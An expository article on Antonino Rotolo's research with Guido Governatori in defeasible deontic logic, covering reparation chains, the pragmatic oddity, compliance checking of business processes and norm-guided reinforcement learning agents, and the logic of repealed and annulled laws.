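# Antonino Rotolo's research on deontic logic and normative reasoning at the University of Bologna

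## Rules, exceptions and violations: the logic Rotolo works with

Antonino Rotolo is an Italian legal philosopher and logician who has been a full professor at the University of Bologna since 2014. He mainly studies deontic logic, the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission, and its use in reasoning about law. According to the University of Bologna's page *Antonino Rotolo*, he earned a degree in philosophy at Bologna in 1995 and a doctorate in the philosophy of law at Padua in 2000, and was a visiting doctoral student in computer science at King's College London in 1998–1999. From 2000 he made several research visits to Brisbane, where Guido Governatori held posts in computer science. Governatori co-wrote most of the work described here.

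The two of them study norms, by which they mean rules that lay down what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted, or what counts as what in law (for example, a person under 18 counts as a minor). They aim to write norms so that a computer can derive the obligations in a given case.

### Why classical logic fits the law badly

Classical logic is monotonic, meaning that a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more premises are added. In law, a new fact can overturn a conclusion. A driver at a red light must stop, but that duty disappears if the vehicle is an ambulance on a call. A drafter could write the exception into the rule, but would then have to rewrite the rule for every later exception.

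Conflicts between rules cause worse trouble, because in classical logic a contradiction entails every sentence. If just two provisions of a tax code required opposite things, one could prove both that a taxpayer owes everything and that she owes nothing.

People break norms, and legal systems have rules for when they do. A contrary-to-duty obligation is one that arises because someone has violated another obligation. Standard deontic logic, the textbook system, treats an act as obligatory when it occurs in every ideal world, which makes it hard to represent duties that exist only because the world is not ideal. Roderick Chisholm gave a famous example of this difficulty in 1963. A man ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them. He does not go. The first two sentences imply that he ought to tell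 them and the last two imply that he ought not to, yet the story is coherent.

### Defeasible logic

For exceptions and conflicts, Governatori and Rotolo rely on defeasible logic, a formalism that goes back to Donald Nute. They set out its parts in Part I of *Changing Legal Systems* (2008). A theory begins with undisputed facts. Strict rules (→) draw indisputable conclusions from indisputable premises. Defeasible rules (⇒) have conclusions that hold unless a contrary rule that is not weaker also applies. Defeaters can block a contrary conclusion but cannot establish one of their own. The superiority relation specifies which rule wins when two conflict.

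Defeaters are the least familiar of these. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri et al., 2012), which Rotolo co-wrote, gives the example of a premium customer who places a special order. A defeater can stop the ordinary duty to pay within seven days from arising for this customer, but it doesn't create a duty to pay later or a duty not to pay.

Every line of a proof has a tag. The tag +∂B means that there is a defeasible proof of B, and −∂B means that a completed search has shown there can be none. The tag −∂B is therefore stronger than not having found a proof yet, but it does not prove ¬B, because −∂B and −∂¬B can both hold. The tags +Δ and −Δ work the same way for proofs that use only facts and strict rules.

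A defeasible proof of B runs in three phases:

1. Find a strict or defeasible rule for B whose premises all carry the tag +∂.
2. Collect every rule for the opposite, ¬B, defeaters included.
3. Rebut each of these counterarguments, either by showing that one of its premises carries −∂ or by producing an applicable rule for B that is stronger.

If B has a strict proof, counterarguments don't matter, and if ¬B has one, B cannot be proved defeasibly. The rule that defeats a counterargument in the third phase need not be the rule that opened the argument in the first, so several rules on the same side can each defeat different counterarguments.

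A water restriction in South East Queensland shows the machinery at work. In January 2007, residents of odd-numbered properties could water their gardens on Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday, and residents of even-numbered ones on Wednesday, Friday and Sunday. All other watering was forbidden. Governatori and Rotolo (2008), in Part II of *Changing Legal Systems*, encode this with three defeasible rules:

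- r: ⇒ ¬watering
- o: OddNumber ⇒ watering
- e: EvenNumber ⇒ watering

Rule r has no premises, so it always applies. The days of the week enter through the superiority relation: on Tuesday o is stronger than r, and on Monday r is stronger than both o and e. (A closing remark in the paper names e as the stronger rule on Tuesday, a slip, since the formulas just above it have o.)

For a house at number 17 on a Tuesday, the only fact is OddNumber. Rule o supports watering, and its premise is a fact, so the first phase succeeds. The second phase finds one counterargument, rule r. It has no premise that could fail, so only a stronger rule can rebut it. On Tuesday o is stronger, so the result is +∂watering, and the household may water. On Monday the search for watering fails because r applies and no rule beats it. The search for ¬watering succeeds because r supports it, e does not apply to an odd-numbered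 house, and o applies but is weaker. The result is +∂¬watering.

If the fact about the house number is removed and the day is again Tuesday, rule o no longer applies, no rule opposes r, and the ban holds. Adding the single fact OddNumber reverses this conclusion, which cannot happen in a monotonic logic.

If nobody had ranked r and o, each would block the other, and the tags would be −∂watering and −∂¬watering. Defeasible logic is sceptical in that neither side of an unresolved conflict follows. This prevents a contradiction from forming and spreading absurd conclusions to the rest of the theory. The caution also has a drawback, which the 2012 paper illustrates with a park where one rule forbids vehicles to enter, another obliges emergency vehicles to enter, and no ranking connects them. For an ambulance, neither the prohibition nor the obligation follows. If "permitted" means only "not provably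 forbidden", which the paper calls weak permission, the ambulance driver may either enter or stay out. Somebody who knows the law has to supply the missing ranking.

Much of defeasible logic's appeal is its speed. In *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*, Maher proved that the time needed to compute a theory's conclusions grows only in proportion to the theory's size. Much of Rotolo's applied work depends on this result. It holds for the propositional form of the logic, in which rules contain no variables ranging over people or things. For the full first-order form, the known guarantee is the much weaker one that a search will eventually find a proof if one exists. Legal rules with variables therefore have to be converted into a finite set of concrete instances before the linear bound applies, and that set may be large.

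Defeasible deontic logic adds obligations, produced by rules with the arrow ⇒O, and permissions, produced by rules with ⇒P. The traffic example becomes "vehicle, redLight ⇒O stop" and "emergency, redLight ⇒P ¬stop", with the second rule superior. An obligation to stop and the fact that the driver did not stop can both hold without contradiction, and together they make a violation.

### Reparation chains

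An exception and a penalty clause differ in law, though they look much alike in writing because each is a further rule with an extra condition. An ambulance that passes a red light has breached no duty, while a debtor who pays late with interest has breached one and made up for it.

Governatori and Rotolo (2006), in *Logic of Violations*, propose that a contrary-to-duty obligation is a special kind of exception that leaves the original duty in force and provides a second, less good way of satisfying the norm. To express this, they introduce the operator ⊗, which resembles an "or" in which the order counts. In the reparation chain a ⊗ b ⊗ c, the first obligation is a. If a fails, b becomes obligatory to compensate for the failure. If b also fails, c becomes obligatory.

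Some statutes state a duty and its penalty together. The 2012 paper cites section 29 of Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009, which forbids unlicensed credit activity and sets a civil penalty of 2,000 penalty units in the same provision. For duties and penalties stated far apart, *Logic of Violations* supplies an inference rule that joins them. Suppose one norm makes A obligatory under conditions Γ, and another makes C obligatory under conditions Δ together with ¬A. The rule then yields the single norm A ⊗ C under conditions Γ and Δ. Applying it repeatedly builds longer chains. A second operation, subsumption, deletes any norm whose content a longer chain already covers. All merging has to come before any deletion, because a norm that looks redundant may still be needed to build another chain.

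An invented example will show the steps. A buyer receives an invoice under a contract with three clauses. She must pay 1,000 euros by day 30. If she has not, she must pay 1,050 euros by day 45. If she has not done that either, she must return the goods. Write p, q and g for the three acts:

- Invoice: p is obligatory.
- Invoice and ¬p: q is obligatory.
- Invoice, ¬p and ¬q: g is obligatory.

The first two clauses merge into p ⊗ q, and the third extends this to p ⊗ q ⊗ g, which makes all three original clauses redundant. *Logic of Violations* calls a situation ideal if it satisfies the first obligation, sub-ideal if it violates the first but satisfies a later one, and non-ideal if it violates them all.

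| What the buyer does | Obligations that arise | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Pays 1,000 euros on day 20 | p | Ideal |
| Pays 1,050 euros on day 40 | p, then q | Sub-ideal |
| Pays nothing and returns the goods | p, then q, then g | Sub-ideal |
| Pays 1,000 euros on day 35, no more, and keeps the goods | p, then q, then g | Non-ideal |

The buyer in the last row has paid the original price five days late and is still in breach of every obligation in the chain. The deadlines are part of what p and q mean. The chain itself does not represent time, and rules that change over time need additional formal tools.

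If the clauses stayed separate, the second and third buyers would each have an unrepaired violation. Governatori and colleagues make the same point with a contract that requires payment within seven days or, failing that, payment with 5% interest or, failing that, payment with 10% interest. A customer who pays the full sum with 10% interest has legally complied. A single chain represents this as a lower grade of compliance, whereas three separate rules would yield two violated clauses and an overall failure.

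This verdict is hard to reconcile with the usual semantics of ideal worlds. If paying late with interest is acceptable, then some acceptable world contains late payment. On the standard definition, whatever happens in an acceptable world is permitted, so late payment would be permitted and there would be nothing to compensate. *Sequence Semantics for Norms and Obligations* (2016), by Governatori, Olivieri, Erica Calardo and Rotolo, avoids this by separating norms from obligations. An obligation exists only if some chain generates it, regardless of what the acceptable worlds have in common.

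A different objection to the merging rule is that it treats every duty that depends on a breach as a repair of that breach, which the law does not always do. Under the chain for the Australian credit act, an unlicensed lender who pays the penalty is in a sub-ideal but acceptable state. Many lawyers would say that a fine punishes the offence but does not repair it. The 2016 paper in effect accepts this distinction when it describes compensatory obligations as only a sub-class of contrary-to-duty obligations. Before the logic can be applied, a person has to interpret the law and decide whether a given penalty belongs to that sub-class.

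An exception to the first obligation in a chain also blocks the second, because in defeasible deontic logic the second element becomes obligatory only if the first is provably obligatory and provably violated. Suppose the invented contract also had a stronger rule under which a buyer need not pay if the seller already owes her the same amount, an exception that the 2012 paper uses too. For such a buyer p never becomes obligatory, so letting day 30 pass is not a violation and the 1,050 euros never fall due.

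The same treatment resolves Chisholm's puzzle. The duty to go and the duty not to tell if one stays away merge into go ⊗ ¬tell. The remaining norm, to tell if one goes, does not apply to someone who stays at home. Staying away in silence is sub-ideal, staying away after announcing a visit is non-ideal, and no contradiction appears. The 2006 system does less well with James Forrester's "gentle murder" paradox, in which one ought not to kill, but if one kills, one ought to kill gently. The paradox depends on killing gently implying killing, and the system's language has no connective to express that. Governatori and Rotolo acknowledge the gap but argue that it is harmless, because their chain, ¬kill ⊗ kill gently, still gives the right answer.

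Logicians have not settled on this solution or any other. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) describes half a century of proposals as complex, and recommends treating an obligation as a global constraint on acceptable worlds, never as a premise for further conclusions. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) requires obligations to be consistent with the known facts. For example, a manager ought to review a budget, and if she has not, she ought not to submit it. Under this requirement, her duty to review it no longer holds once her failure to do so is assumed as a fact. Governatori, Rotolo and their co-authors disagree on substance, because they hold that the first duty must survive its breach for there to be a violation to repair.

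### The pragmatic oddity

A logic that keeps a duty in force after it is violated can produce what Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot named the pragmatic oddity. For example, someone ought to keep a promise, and if she breaks it she ought to apologise. Once she breaks it, both duties are in force. Many deontic logics contain an aggregation principle that combines any two obligations into one: from Oa and Ob, infer O(a ∧ b). Under this principle, she has a single duty to keep her promise and apologise for not keeping it.

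Prakken and Sergot responded by making the second duty a different kind of obligation, tied to the context of the breach. Others drop aggregation altogether, which also rules out harmless combinations. Xavier Parent and Leendert van der Torre suggested combining two obligations only if neither depends on the violation of the other. Governatori and Rotolo turned this suggestion into a condition on proofs in *A computational model for pragmatic oddity* (2019), and developed it with Silvano Colombo Tosatto in a paper for the conference volume *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2021), edited by Liu, Marra and colleagues. In their version, O(a ∧ b) follows if Oa and Ob both have proofs, ¬a does not occur in the proof before Ob, and ¬b does not occur before Oa.

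The result of this test can depend on the order of lines in a proof, which is partly a matter of choice. Suppose the promise-breaker also insulted her friend and owes an apology for that in any case. A proof that begins with the broken promise blocks the combined duty, but another proof from the same rules and facts allows it by deriving the apology from the insult before mentioning the broken promise. In *Avoiding Pragmatic Oddity*, Governatori, Colombo Tosatto and Rotolo (2022) identify this defect in their own method and replace the test. To determine whether Ob depends on the violation of a, the new test removes from the theory the fact ¬a and every rule that could establish it, then recomputes the consequences in stages from nothing. If Ob still follows, it is independent of the violation.

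In the plain promise case, deleting the breach removes the duty to apologise, so the two duties do not combine. With the insult added, the duty to apologise remains after the deletion, and the two duties correctly combine, because the friend is owed an apology whether or not the promise is kept. The test also detects indirect dependence, for instance where the breach only disables a rule that would otherwise have cancelled the second duty. It runs in time polynomial in the size of the theory.

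Governatori, Colombo Tosatto and Rotolo accept that the two duties hold at once and object only to a joint duty that nobody could fulfil. Their solution leaves both duties in place. For Prakken and Sergot, the two duties were already strange together, because every ideal world would then contain no dog and also a sign warning of the dog. A reader who agrees with them will still see a problem.

### Lang's translation into classical modal logic

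Is ⊗ really a new logical idea, or a convenient abbreviation? Timo Lang, a logician at TU Vienna, gave a partial answer that is independent of Rotolo's group. Lang (2021), in *A Reduction in Violation Logic*, translates a chain such as a ⊗ b ⊗ c into the formula

Oa ∧ (¬a → Ob) ∧ (¬a ∧ ¬b → Oc).

The chain a ⊗ b ⊗ c means that a is obligatory, that b is obligatory if a fails, and that c is obligatory if both fail. Lang proves that for a large class of formulas, those in which chains occur only as assumptions, a formula is a theorem of violation logic if and only if its translation is a theorem of the underlying modal logic, which has no ⊗. His running example is a ban on weekend parking downtown, with a fine for breaking it. Any duties that follow from the chain also follow from the translated formula.

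Lang's translation shows that validity in this fragment is decidable and coNP-complete, about as hard as checking whether a formula of ordinary propositional logic is always true. He knew of no earlier decidability result for these logics. Much of the debate over the right axioms for ⊗ also becomes less urgent, because many rival axiom sets prove the same theorems within the fragment. But the theorem makes it hard to maintain that ⊗ expresses something that older logics cannot, at least when it comes to deriving obligations.

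The theorem does not cover how new chains are derived, which is the purpose of the 2006 merging rule, or when one chain implies another. Lang also shows that in the basic system no translation makes a chain equivalent to a formula without ⊗, although adding two axioms would make his own translation do so. The theorem also does not apply to systems in which a ⊗ ¬a counts as trivially true, and the 2006 paper contains that equivalence. It does not involve defeaters or the superiority relation, so it does not affect the treatment of exceptions.

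The largest omission appears in the invoice example. Translating p ⊗ q ⊗ g gives back the contract's three original clauses. From these one can compute the right duty for every buyer in the table at every stage, but not that the buyer who paid 1,050 euros on day 40 has complied with the contract. The clauses were merged to provide that verdict.

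## Checking compliance: company processes and software agents

The invoice example used a reparation chain to grade one buyer's course of action. A company's procedures allow many, and the company would like to know before adopting them whether any breaks the law. In *A conceptually rich model of business process compliance*, Governatori and Rotolo (2010) developed an algorithm for compliance checking, or testing whether a course of action meets the obligations in force at each step or repairs its violations. Their *Norm Compliance in Business Process Modeling*, also published in 2010, deals with obligations about the structure of a process, such as a requirement that one task come before another.

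### Checking a process run by run

A process model is a diagram of tasks. Connectors put the tasks in sequence, offer a choice between them or let them go on in parallel. A run is one path through the diagram from start to finish. Somebody has to annotate each task with its effects, written as literals, which are simple statements or their negations, such as "acknowledged" or "¬resolved". For each run, the checker then repeats four steps after every task:

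1. Add the task's effects to the facts. A new effect replaces any earlier fact that contradicts it.
2. Apply the rules to the updated facts to find which obligations come into force.
3. Add the obligations carried over from earlier tasks.
4. Mark each obligation as fulfilled, violated or pending, and look for a repair of each violation.

The fourth step depends on the kind of obligation. *Proving Regulatory Compliance* (Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and van Beest, 2021) defines an obligation by three conditions on the facts: a trigger, a requirement and a deadline. The requirement must hold at least once between trigger and deadline for an achievement obligation, and at every step between them for a maintenance obligation. The checker has no clock, so the diagram needs a step at which "two working days have passed" becomes true.

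Governatori (2014) points out in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* that Australia's 2012 consumer code for telephone companies contains both achievement and maintenance obligations. A company has an achievement obligation to acknowledge an emailed complaint within two working days. It has a maintenance obligation not to pursue a disputed amount while it knows that the complaint about the bill is unresolved and under investigation. Some achievement obligations can be met in advance. Australian law requires reports of certain cash movements before the cash moves, but a company cannot acknowledge a complaint before it arrives. Some achievement obligations also remain in force after their deadline. For example, a company that misses the two-day deadline must still acknowledge the complaint.

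Suppose a phone company uses the following invented process. Staff receive an emailed complaint about a bill. They either acknowledge it the next day, or let two working days pass and then acknowledge it and credit the customer 20 dollars, as company policy requires in such cases. They either investigate straight away or first send the bill to a debt collector. Finally they resolve the complaint. Two rules cover the case:

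- emailedComplaint ⇒O acknowledge ⊗ credit
- disputedAmount, ¬resolved ⇒O ¬collect

In the run where staff miss the deadline but do not call in the debt collector, both rules apply when the complaint arrives, so the company must acknowledge it and must not collect. After two working days without an acknowledgment, the first duty is violated and the chain makes the credit obligatory. Staff then repair the violation by acknowledging the complaint and paying the credit. The credit alone would not be enough, because the duty to acknowledge continues after its deadline. When staff resolve the complaint, "resolved" replaces "¬resolved" among the facts, and the ban on collection ends without a breach.

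| Run | Duty to acknowledge | Ban on collection | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time, no collector | Fulfilled | Respected | Compliant |
| Late with credit, no collector | Violated, then repaired | Respected | Compliant by repair |
| On time, collector | Fulfilled | Violated | Not compliant |
| Late with credit, collector | Violated, then repaired | Violated | Not compliant |

A process complies fully if every run complies and partially if at least one does. This one complies only partially. Removing the debt collector makes it fully compliant if the company counts repaired runs as compliant. If the company wants no violations, it must also remove the late branch.

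The difference between an exception and a repair can affect other duties too. Governatori shows this with an invented privacy act in *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014). The act forbids anyone to collect personal information without a court order, but excuses an illegal collection if the collector destroys the data before looking at it. Only those who may collect personal information may collect medical information. A firm with no court order collects both and then destroys the personal data unread. This repairs the first breach, but the firm never had permission to collect personal data, so its collection of medical data is still a violation.

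Governatori uses this example to criticize linear temporal logic, a standard language for verifying hardware and software, which has operators for "always" and "eventually". One natural translation writes a prohibition as "always not" and a permission as "eventually". But "eventually A" is true as soon as A happens, so the illegal collection would count as its own permission and would also permit the medical collection. This is a good reason to reject the translation, though a temporal logic with separate symbols for obligation and permission might still do better.

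### A trial on a telecoms code

Governatori built a checker called Regorous around the algorithm he had developed with Rotolo, and tried it on the complaints section of the telecoms code in May and June 2012. Rotolo did not co-author the study. The section has about 100 clauses, and the code defines about 120 terms. Encoding the section by hand took seven entries in the superiority relation and 176 rules, 33 of which only define terms. The rules contain 90 distinct achievement obligations and 11 maintenance obligations.

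The company that took part had no diagrams of its processes, so the researchers drew them with its staff. Regorous found several places where existing practice would break the new code. The company knew of some, but others were new to its analysts, who accepted them as genuine. After corrections there were six process models. Regorous checked five in seconds. The largest, with 41 tasks and 12 decision points, took about 40 seconds on a laptop.

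This is decent evidence that the method can handle a real code and find real problems. However, Governatori does not report how many violations the tool missed or wrongly flagged, and he was evaluating his own software. The encoding is also dated. According to ACMA, Australia's communications regulator, the complaint rules are now in a 2018 industry standard, with newer provisions on network outages.

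Encoding rules takes a lot of work for anyone who uses this approach. In *Deontic Logic Reified*, Robaldo calls the manual effort a key limitation of his own system, and an earlier project of his needed 966 formulas to represent the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. He also cites a comparison in which the fastest tools were based on answer set programming, a general style of logic programming. They beat SPINdle, the program that Regorous uses to compute the conclusions of its rules. But he considers a superiority relation far more intuitive for lawyers than the way the answer set programming tools handle exceptions.

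### Why checking every run can be intractable

Maher's linear bound means that the obligations at one step of one run can be computed quickly, but a process can have too many runs to check one by one. Twenty two-way choices in a row produce more than a million runs, and ten parallel tasks can occur in 3,628,800 different orders.

In *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation*, Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Van Beest (2020) give a method that checks full compliance for some processes in polynomial time, without listing every possible run. The process must have no loops and its branches must nest properly, and every condition in the obligations must be a single literal. Their 2021 paper shows that if an obligation can be a compound formula, checking full compliance is coNP-complete, even with only one obligation that is in force from start to finish.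 No known method can therefore always rule out bad runs in polynomial time.

The polynomial method handles any number of obligations with triggers and deadlines, while the hardness result holds even for a single obligation without a trigger or deadline. The difficulty therefore comes from the compound formulas. To check a literal such as "acknowledged", one only has to look at the tasks annotated with it. But whether "acknowledged or credited, and not sent to a collector" holds depends on the combination of choices made earlier in the run. These are worst-case results, and a real process can be much easier to check, as the 40 seconds in the telecoms trial show.

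### Agents with intentions

A process model fixes the available tasks in advance, whereas a software agent chooses actions to pursue its goals. In *BIO logical agents* (2008), Governatori and Rotolo gave such an agent separate defeasible rules for deriving its beliefs, intentions and obligations. When rules of different kinds conflict, the agent's type determines which kind takes precedence. In a social agent, for example, obligations override intentions.

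Imagine that the phone company hands its billing to a software agent with two rules:

- overdue ⇒INT collect
- disputedAmount ⇒O ¬collect

A bill is overdue and the customer disputes it, so both rules apply. If the agent is social, the obligation rule defeats the intention rule and the agent forms no intention to collect. If intentions prevail, the agent sets out to collect, and a compliance checker would record a violation as soon as it did. If the customer withdrew the dispute, the obligation rule would no longer apply, and either agent would intend to collect.

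The 2008 paper is also a source for rule conversion, which derives new obligations and permissions from rules about what counts as what. *Stable Normative Explanations* (2022), by Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, illustrates it with football. If the ball crossing the goal line counts as scoring, and the crossing is permitted, then scoring is permitted.

Robaldo and Liga, in *On the interplay between entailments among obligations and their violations*, object to this device, although they praise defeasible deontic logic as the only modern deontic logic with a direct way to represent penalties. If John must buy a bicycle, and bicycles count as vehicles, conversion gives him a second duty, to buy a vehicle, but it is unclear what the penalty for breaking that second duty would be. Robaldo and Liga would use counts-as rules only to test whether someone has fulfilled a duty, so that buying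 a bicycle satisfies a duty to buy a vehicle.

The objection matters for compliance checking. Suppose the law requires John to buy a bicycle or, if he doesn't, to pay a fine that repairs the breach. He buys nothing and pays the fine. The converted duty to buy a vehicle is still violated and has no repair attached, so a checker that counted it separately would find John non-compliant even though he had done everything the law required.

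### Judging a learning agent's actions

An agent trained by reinforcement learning learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, and has no intention rules to defeat. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), Neufeld, of TU Wien, used defeasible deontic logic to judge such an agent as it learned to play a simplified Pac-Man. Rotolo took no part in the experiments. The judging software came from a 2021 paper that Neufeld wrote with Governatori and two others.

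The first maze was a grid of five squares by three, with 11 food pellets, one ghost and one power pellet. Pac-Man gained 500 points for eating all the food, lost 500 if the ghost caught him and lost one point per time step. After eating the power pellet, he could eat the ghost for another 200 points. The norms forbade this indirectly:

- Pac-Man must be benevolent.
- Eating a person counts as not being benevolent.
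- Eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person.

At each step the software translated the state of the game into facts, added the norms and used SPINdle to check whether a given action was provably forbidden. Neufeld used the result either to have a supervisor block forbidden actions during play or to penalize the agent for each forbidden action during training, so that it had to balance penalties against points. Neufeld proved that the size of the penalty does not affect which strategies are the most compliant, because doubling the penalty doubles every strategy's total penalty. Training took 9,000 games and testing 1,000.

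| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Ordinary training, supervised | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0.0 |
| Trained with penalties | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Trained with penalties, supervised | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

Supervision alone stopped the violations but ruined the agent's play. Neufeld compares this to a car that finds out a road is private only when it gets there and has to turn back, when it could have planned another route from the start. With penalties alone, the agent learned to plan around the norm but still broke it about once every seven games. Combining the two worked best. Pac-Man ate only one ghost in 1,000 games, by accident, when he ran into it just as he ate the power pellet.

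New problems arose in a larger maze with two ghosts, where the agent estimated the value of its actions from a few features of the scene. When one training method gave compliance absolute priority over points, Pac-Man stayed where he started because he could not violate anything there. A second method, which weighed penalties against points, cut the number of ghosts eaten from about 1.67 per game to 0.034 without supervision, and the agent still won 91.9% of its games.

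These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since the agents were tiny and the mazes simple. Neufeld's method also handles contrary-to-duty obligations poorly. If an agent fails to do a and then ought to do b, it receives the same penalty whether it does b or something useless, so it has no incentive to repair a violation. Neufeld suggested grading penalties by how much of the normative system an action violates, but had not tested this.

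### Who supplies the labels?

A checker needs a description of the situation in the terms that the rules use. The Pac-Man software relied on a function that labels each state of the game with the statements true in it, and the game program always stores the ghosts' positions. A phone company has no such function. The ban on collecting a disputed amount lasts until the complaint is resolved to the customer's satisfaction. If staff record a complaint as resolved while the customer is still unhappy, the checker wrongly lifts the ban and approves the collection, even though all its inferences are correct.

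One reply is that counts-as rules make part of the labelling explicit. Pac-Man's norms define benevolence in terms of eating people, and eating people in terms of eating ghosts, so anyone who thinks a ghost is not a person can find the rule and dispute it. This makes the interpretation easier to criticise, but the logic does not cover the last step, from an observation to the lowest-level term.

Robaldo and Liga note that to prove John never paid 100 pounds, the police would have to rule out cash, cards and every other means of payment. The law therefore often requires the person under the duty to keep evidence, such as an invoice, because a missing document is much easier to detect than a missing payment. This works well for payments and deadlines, but less well for the telecoms code's requirement that companies treat complaints with fairness and courtesy, since a record of what was said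 does not settle whether it was fair.

An agent may also fail to act on correct labels. In the larger maze, Neufeld added a rule permitting Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones. The logic distinguished the two correctly, but the agent kept avoiding both because one of its features counted nearby ghosts regardless of colour. With a separate feature for each colour, it ate 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ones per game. Neufeld had to find and fix the problem by hand, and warns that this may not be feasible in more complex settings.

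Ethical norms make labelling even harder because, unlike statutes, they have no official text and no courts to settle disputes about their terms. Whoever builds the system has to decide what counts as harm or benevolence and which duties outrank others, and people with different moral theories will decide differently. Ethical norms need no new formal tools, though, as the duty of benevolence shows. Rotolo has worked on moral as well as legal reasoning, and the University of Bologna lists "Dialogues on moral theories", which he wrote with Francesco Olivieri, Régis Riveret, Governatori and Serena Villata for a 2018 conference on deontic logic in Utrecht.

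### Verdicts that survive new facts

Even with correct labels, a new fact can overturn a verdict. For example, Australian law lets people withhold information about some old convictions, but makes an exception for certain bodies that vet people who work with children. Governatori and colleagues therefore defined a stable normative explanation as a set of facts that supports a legal conclusion and continues to support it when any other facts consistent with the set are added.

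Di Florio, Governatori and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Normative Explanations*, a paper that Rotolo also co-wrote, give an example based on credit law:

- Credit activity is forbidden.
- A person with a credit licence may engage in it.
- So may an employee who acts for a licensed employer.
- A banned person may not.
- An insolvent person is banned.

Each permission overrides the general prohibition, and the ban overrides both permissions. If we know only that a woman has a licence, we conclude that she may offer credit. Her licence is an unstable explanation for this verdict, because learning that she is insolvent would reverse it. If she is insolvent, she may not offer credit. Her insolvency is a stable explanation, because neither having a licence nor working for a licensed employer would change the verdict.

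Checking this by brute force is easy in a case this small. Besides insolvency, three facts could matter: whether she has a licence, whether she is an employee acting for someone else, and whether that person has a licence. Each may be true, false or unknown, which gives 27 combinations. With 20 such facts there are about 3.5 billion. Governatori and colleagues proved that deciding whether an explanation is stable is coNP-complete, even though each combination can be evaluated in polynomial time. They conclude that a program that questions a user to find out which facts would secure a legal outcome is not feasible in general without shortcuts, which they had not yet developed.

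A stable explanation also reduces the labelling work. In the insolvent woman's case, someone has to check only the record of her insolvency, not whether she has a licence. The explanation is guaranteed to hold when facts are added, but it no longer holds if the record is mistaken or the legislature repeals the rule that bans insolvent people.

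## Repealed and annulled laws: how a legal system changes

When a rule is removed from the law, courts have to decide what happens to the conclusions people drew from it while it was in force. Governatori and Rotolo discuss such a case in Part I of *Changing Legal Systems*. A norm in force in 2006 classes anyone with an annual income below 5,000 euros as needy, and a second norm gives needy people the right to live for free in a council house. In 2007 the first norm is removed. A court would then have to decide whether a tenant on 4,000 euros a year who moved in during 2006 keeps the house.

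Annulment removes a norm *ex tunc* ("from then"), so the law treats it as absent since 2006 and the right to the house disappears. Abrogation normally works *ex nunc* ("from now"). The norm stops producing effects, but its earlier effects stand, so the tenant stays in the house.

Suppose the legislature also lowers the threshold for neediness to 3,000 euros in 2007 and makes needy people eligible for medical aid. Jurists may argue that after an abrogation the tenant keeps the house but gets no medical aid, because she is not needy by the 2007 standard. An indirect effect of the old norm (the house) survives, while its direct effect (the label "needy") does not. In other cases, all past effects survive, or only some. Terminology also varies between countries, so Governatori and Rotolo looked for a logic that could express each of these patterns regardless of the legal terms used.

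### Belief change and the top tax rate

The standard theory of belief change was the obvious place to look for a model of legal change, since it began with law. Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson first studied how a legal code changes when someone adds or removes a norm. In 1985, with Peter Gärdenfors, they turned this work into a general theory, now called AGM after their initials. It deals with sets of sentences that contain all their own consequences. Expansion adds a sentence, contraction removes one, and revision adds one while keeping the set consistent. The theory includes postulates for how a rational change should behave, one of which requires a revised set always to contain the new sentence. In their 2021 survey *Time, Defeasible Logic and Belief Revision*, Tamargo, Martinez and colleagues, including Rotolo, remark that this requirement suits a legislature enacting a norm better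 than a person deciding what to believe.

AGM's founders took contraction to correspond to the removal of a norm. To test this, Governatori and Rotolo defined contraction for defeasible logic as follows. Compute everything that follows from the theory, delete the unwanted conclusion, and write a new theory in which each remaining conclusion is a rule of its own. This procedure satisfies all the AGM postulates. They then applied it to one norm and one taxpayer, Nino:

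- Norm: HighIncome ⇒ TopMarginalRate
- Fact: HighIncome

It follows that Nino has a high income and that he pays the top rate. Contracting by HighIncome, perhaps because the evidence about his earnings was wrong, leaves only TopMarginalRate, and the new theory consists of the single rule "⇒ TopMarginalRate". This rule has no premises, so correcting a fact about Nino has changed the law to make everyone pay the top rate, regardless of income.

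The AGM procedure also goes wrong when the target is a norm, which is what legislatures repeal, rather than a fact. Given the fact A and the rules A ⇒ B and B ⇒ C, contracting by B leaves C in place, although C rested entirely on B. The tenant would stop being needy but keep her house, even after an annulment. Deleting everything that B supports would remove too much, because another rule, A ⇒ C, may support C independently. The AGM postulates constrain only the set of conclusions, which doesn't record which rule produced each one, so they cannot rule out absurd legislation.

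### Blocking a rule or deleting it

Governatori and Rotolo next tried base revision, which changes the rules but not the facts. One technique keeps the unwanted rule and adds a defeater against its conclusion. The defeater must be stronger than the unwanted rule but weaker than every other rule for the same conclusion. In the housing case, a defeater against "needy" disables the 2006 norm and so removes the right to the house. Anyone who counts as needy under another norm is unaffected.

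This technique breaks the AGM postulate that contraction never adds a conclusion, as would any sceptical logic. For example, if A holds and the unranked rules ⇒ B and A ⇒ ¬B conflict, neither B nor ¬B follows, but B follows once A is removed. The legal objection is more serious. The technique keeps the annulled norm in the system and attaches an exception to it, which describes a derogation, such as a special regional rule, better than an annulment.

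Deleting the rule outright correctly models annulment but not abrogation, because the theory can then no longer derive even the rights the tenant acquired in 2006.

For abrogation they therefore tried replacing B with a new symbol, B′. A defeater blocks B, and every rule that has B as a premise gets a copy with B′ instead. The tenant is no longer needy, but she is "needy′", which is enough for the house. As the jurists wanted, she gets the house but not the medical aid, provided the medical aid rule is added later. If that rule is already in the theory, it is copied too, and she receives the aid. The definition also introduces B′ without conditions, so everybody gets a free house unless B′ is restricted to people who were needy under the old norm. Nor can the definition represent an abrogation that should leave B itself in place.

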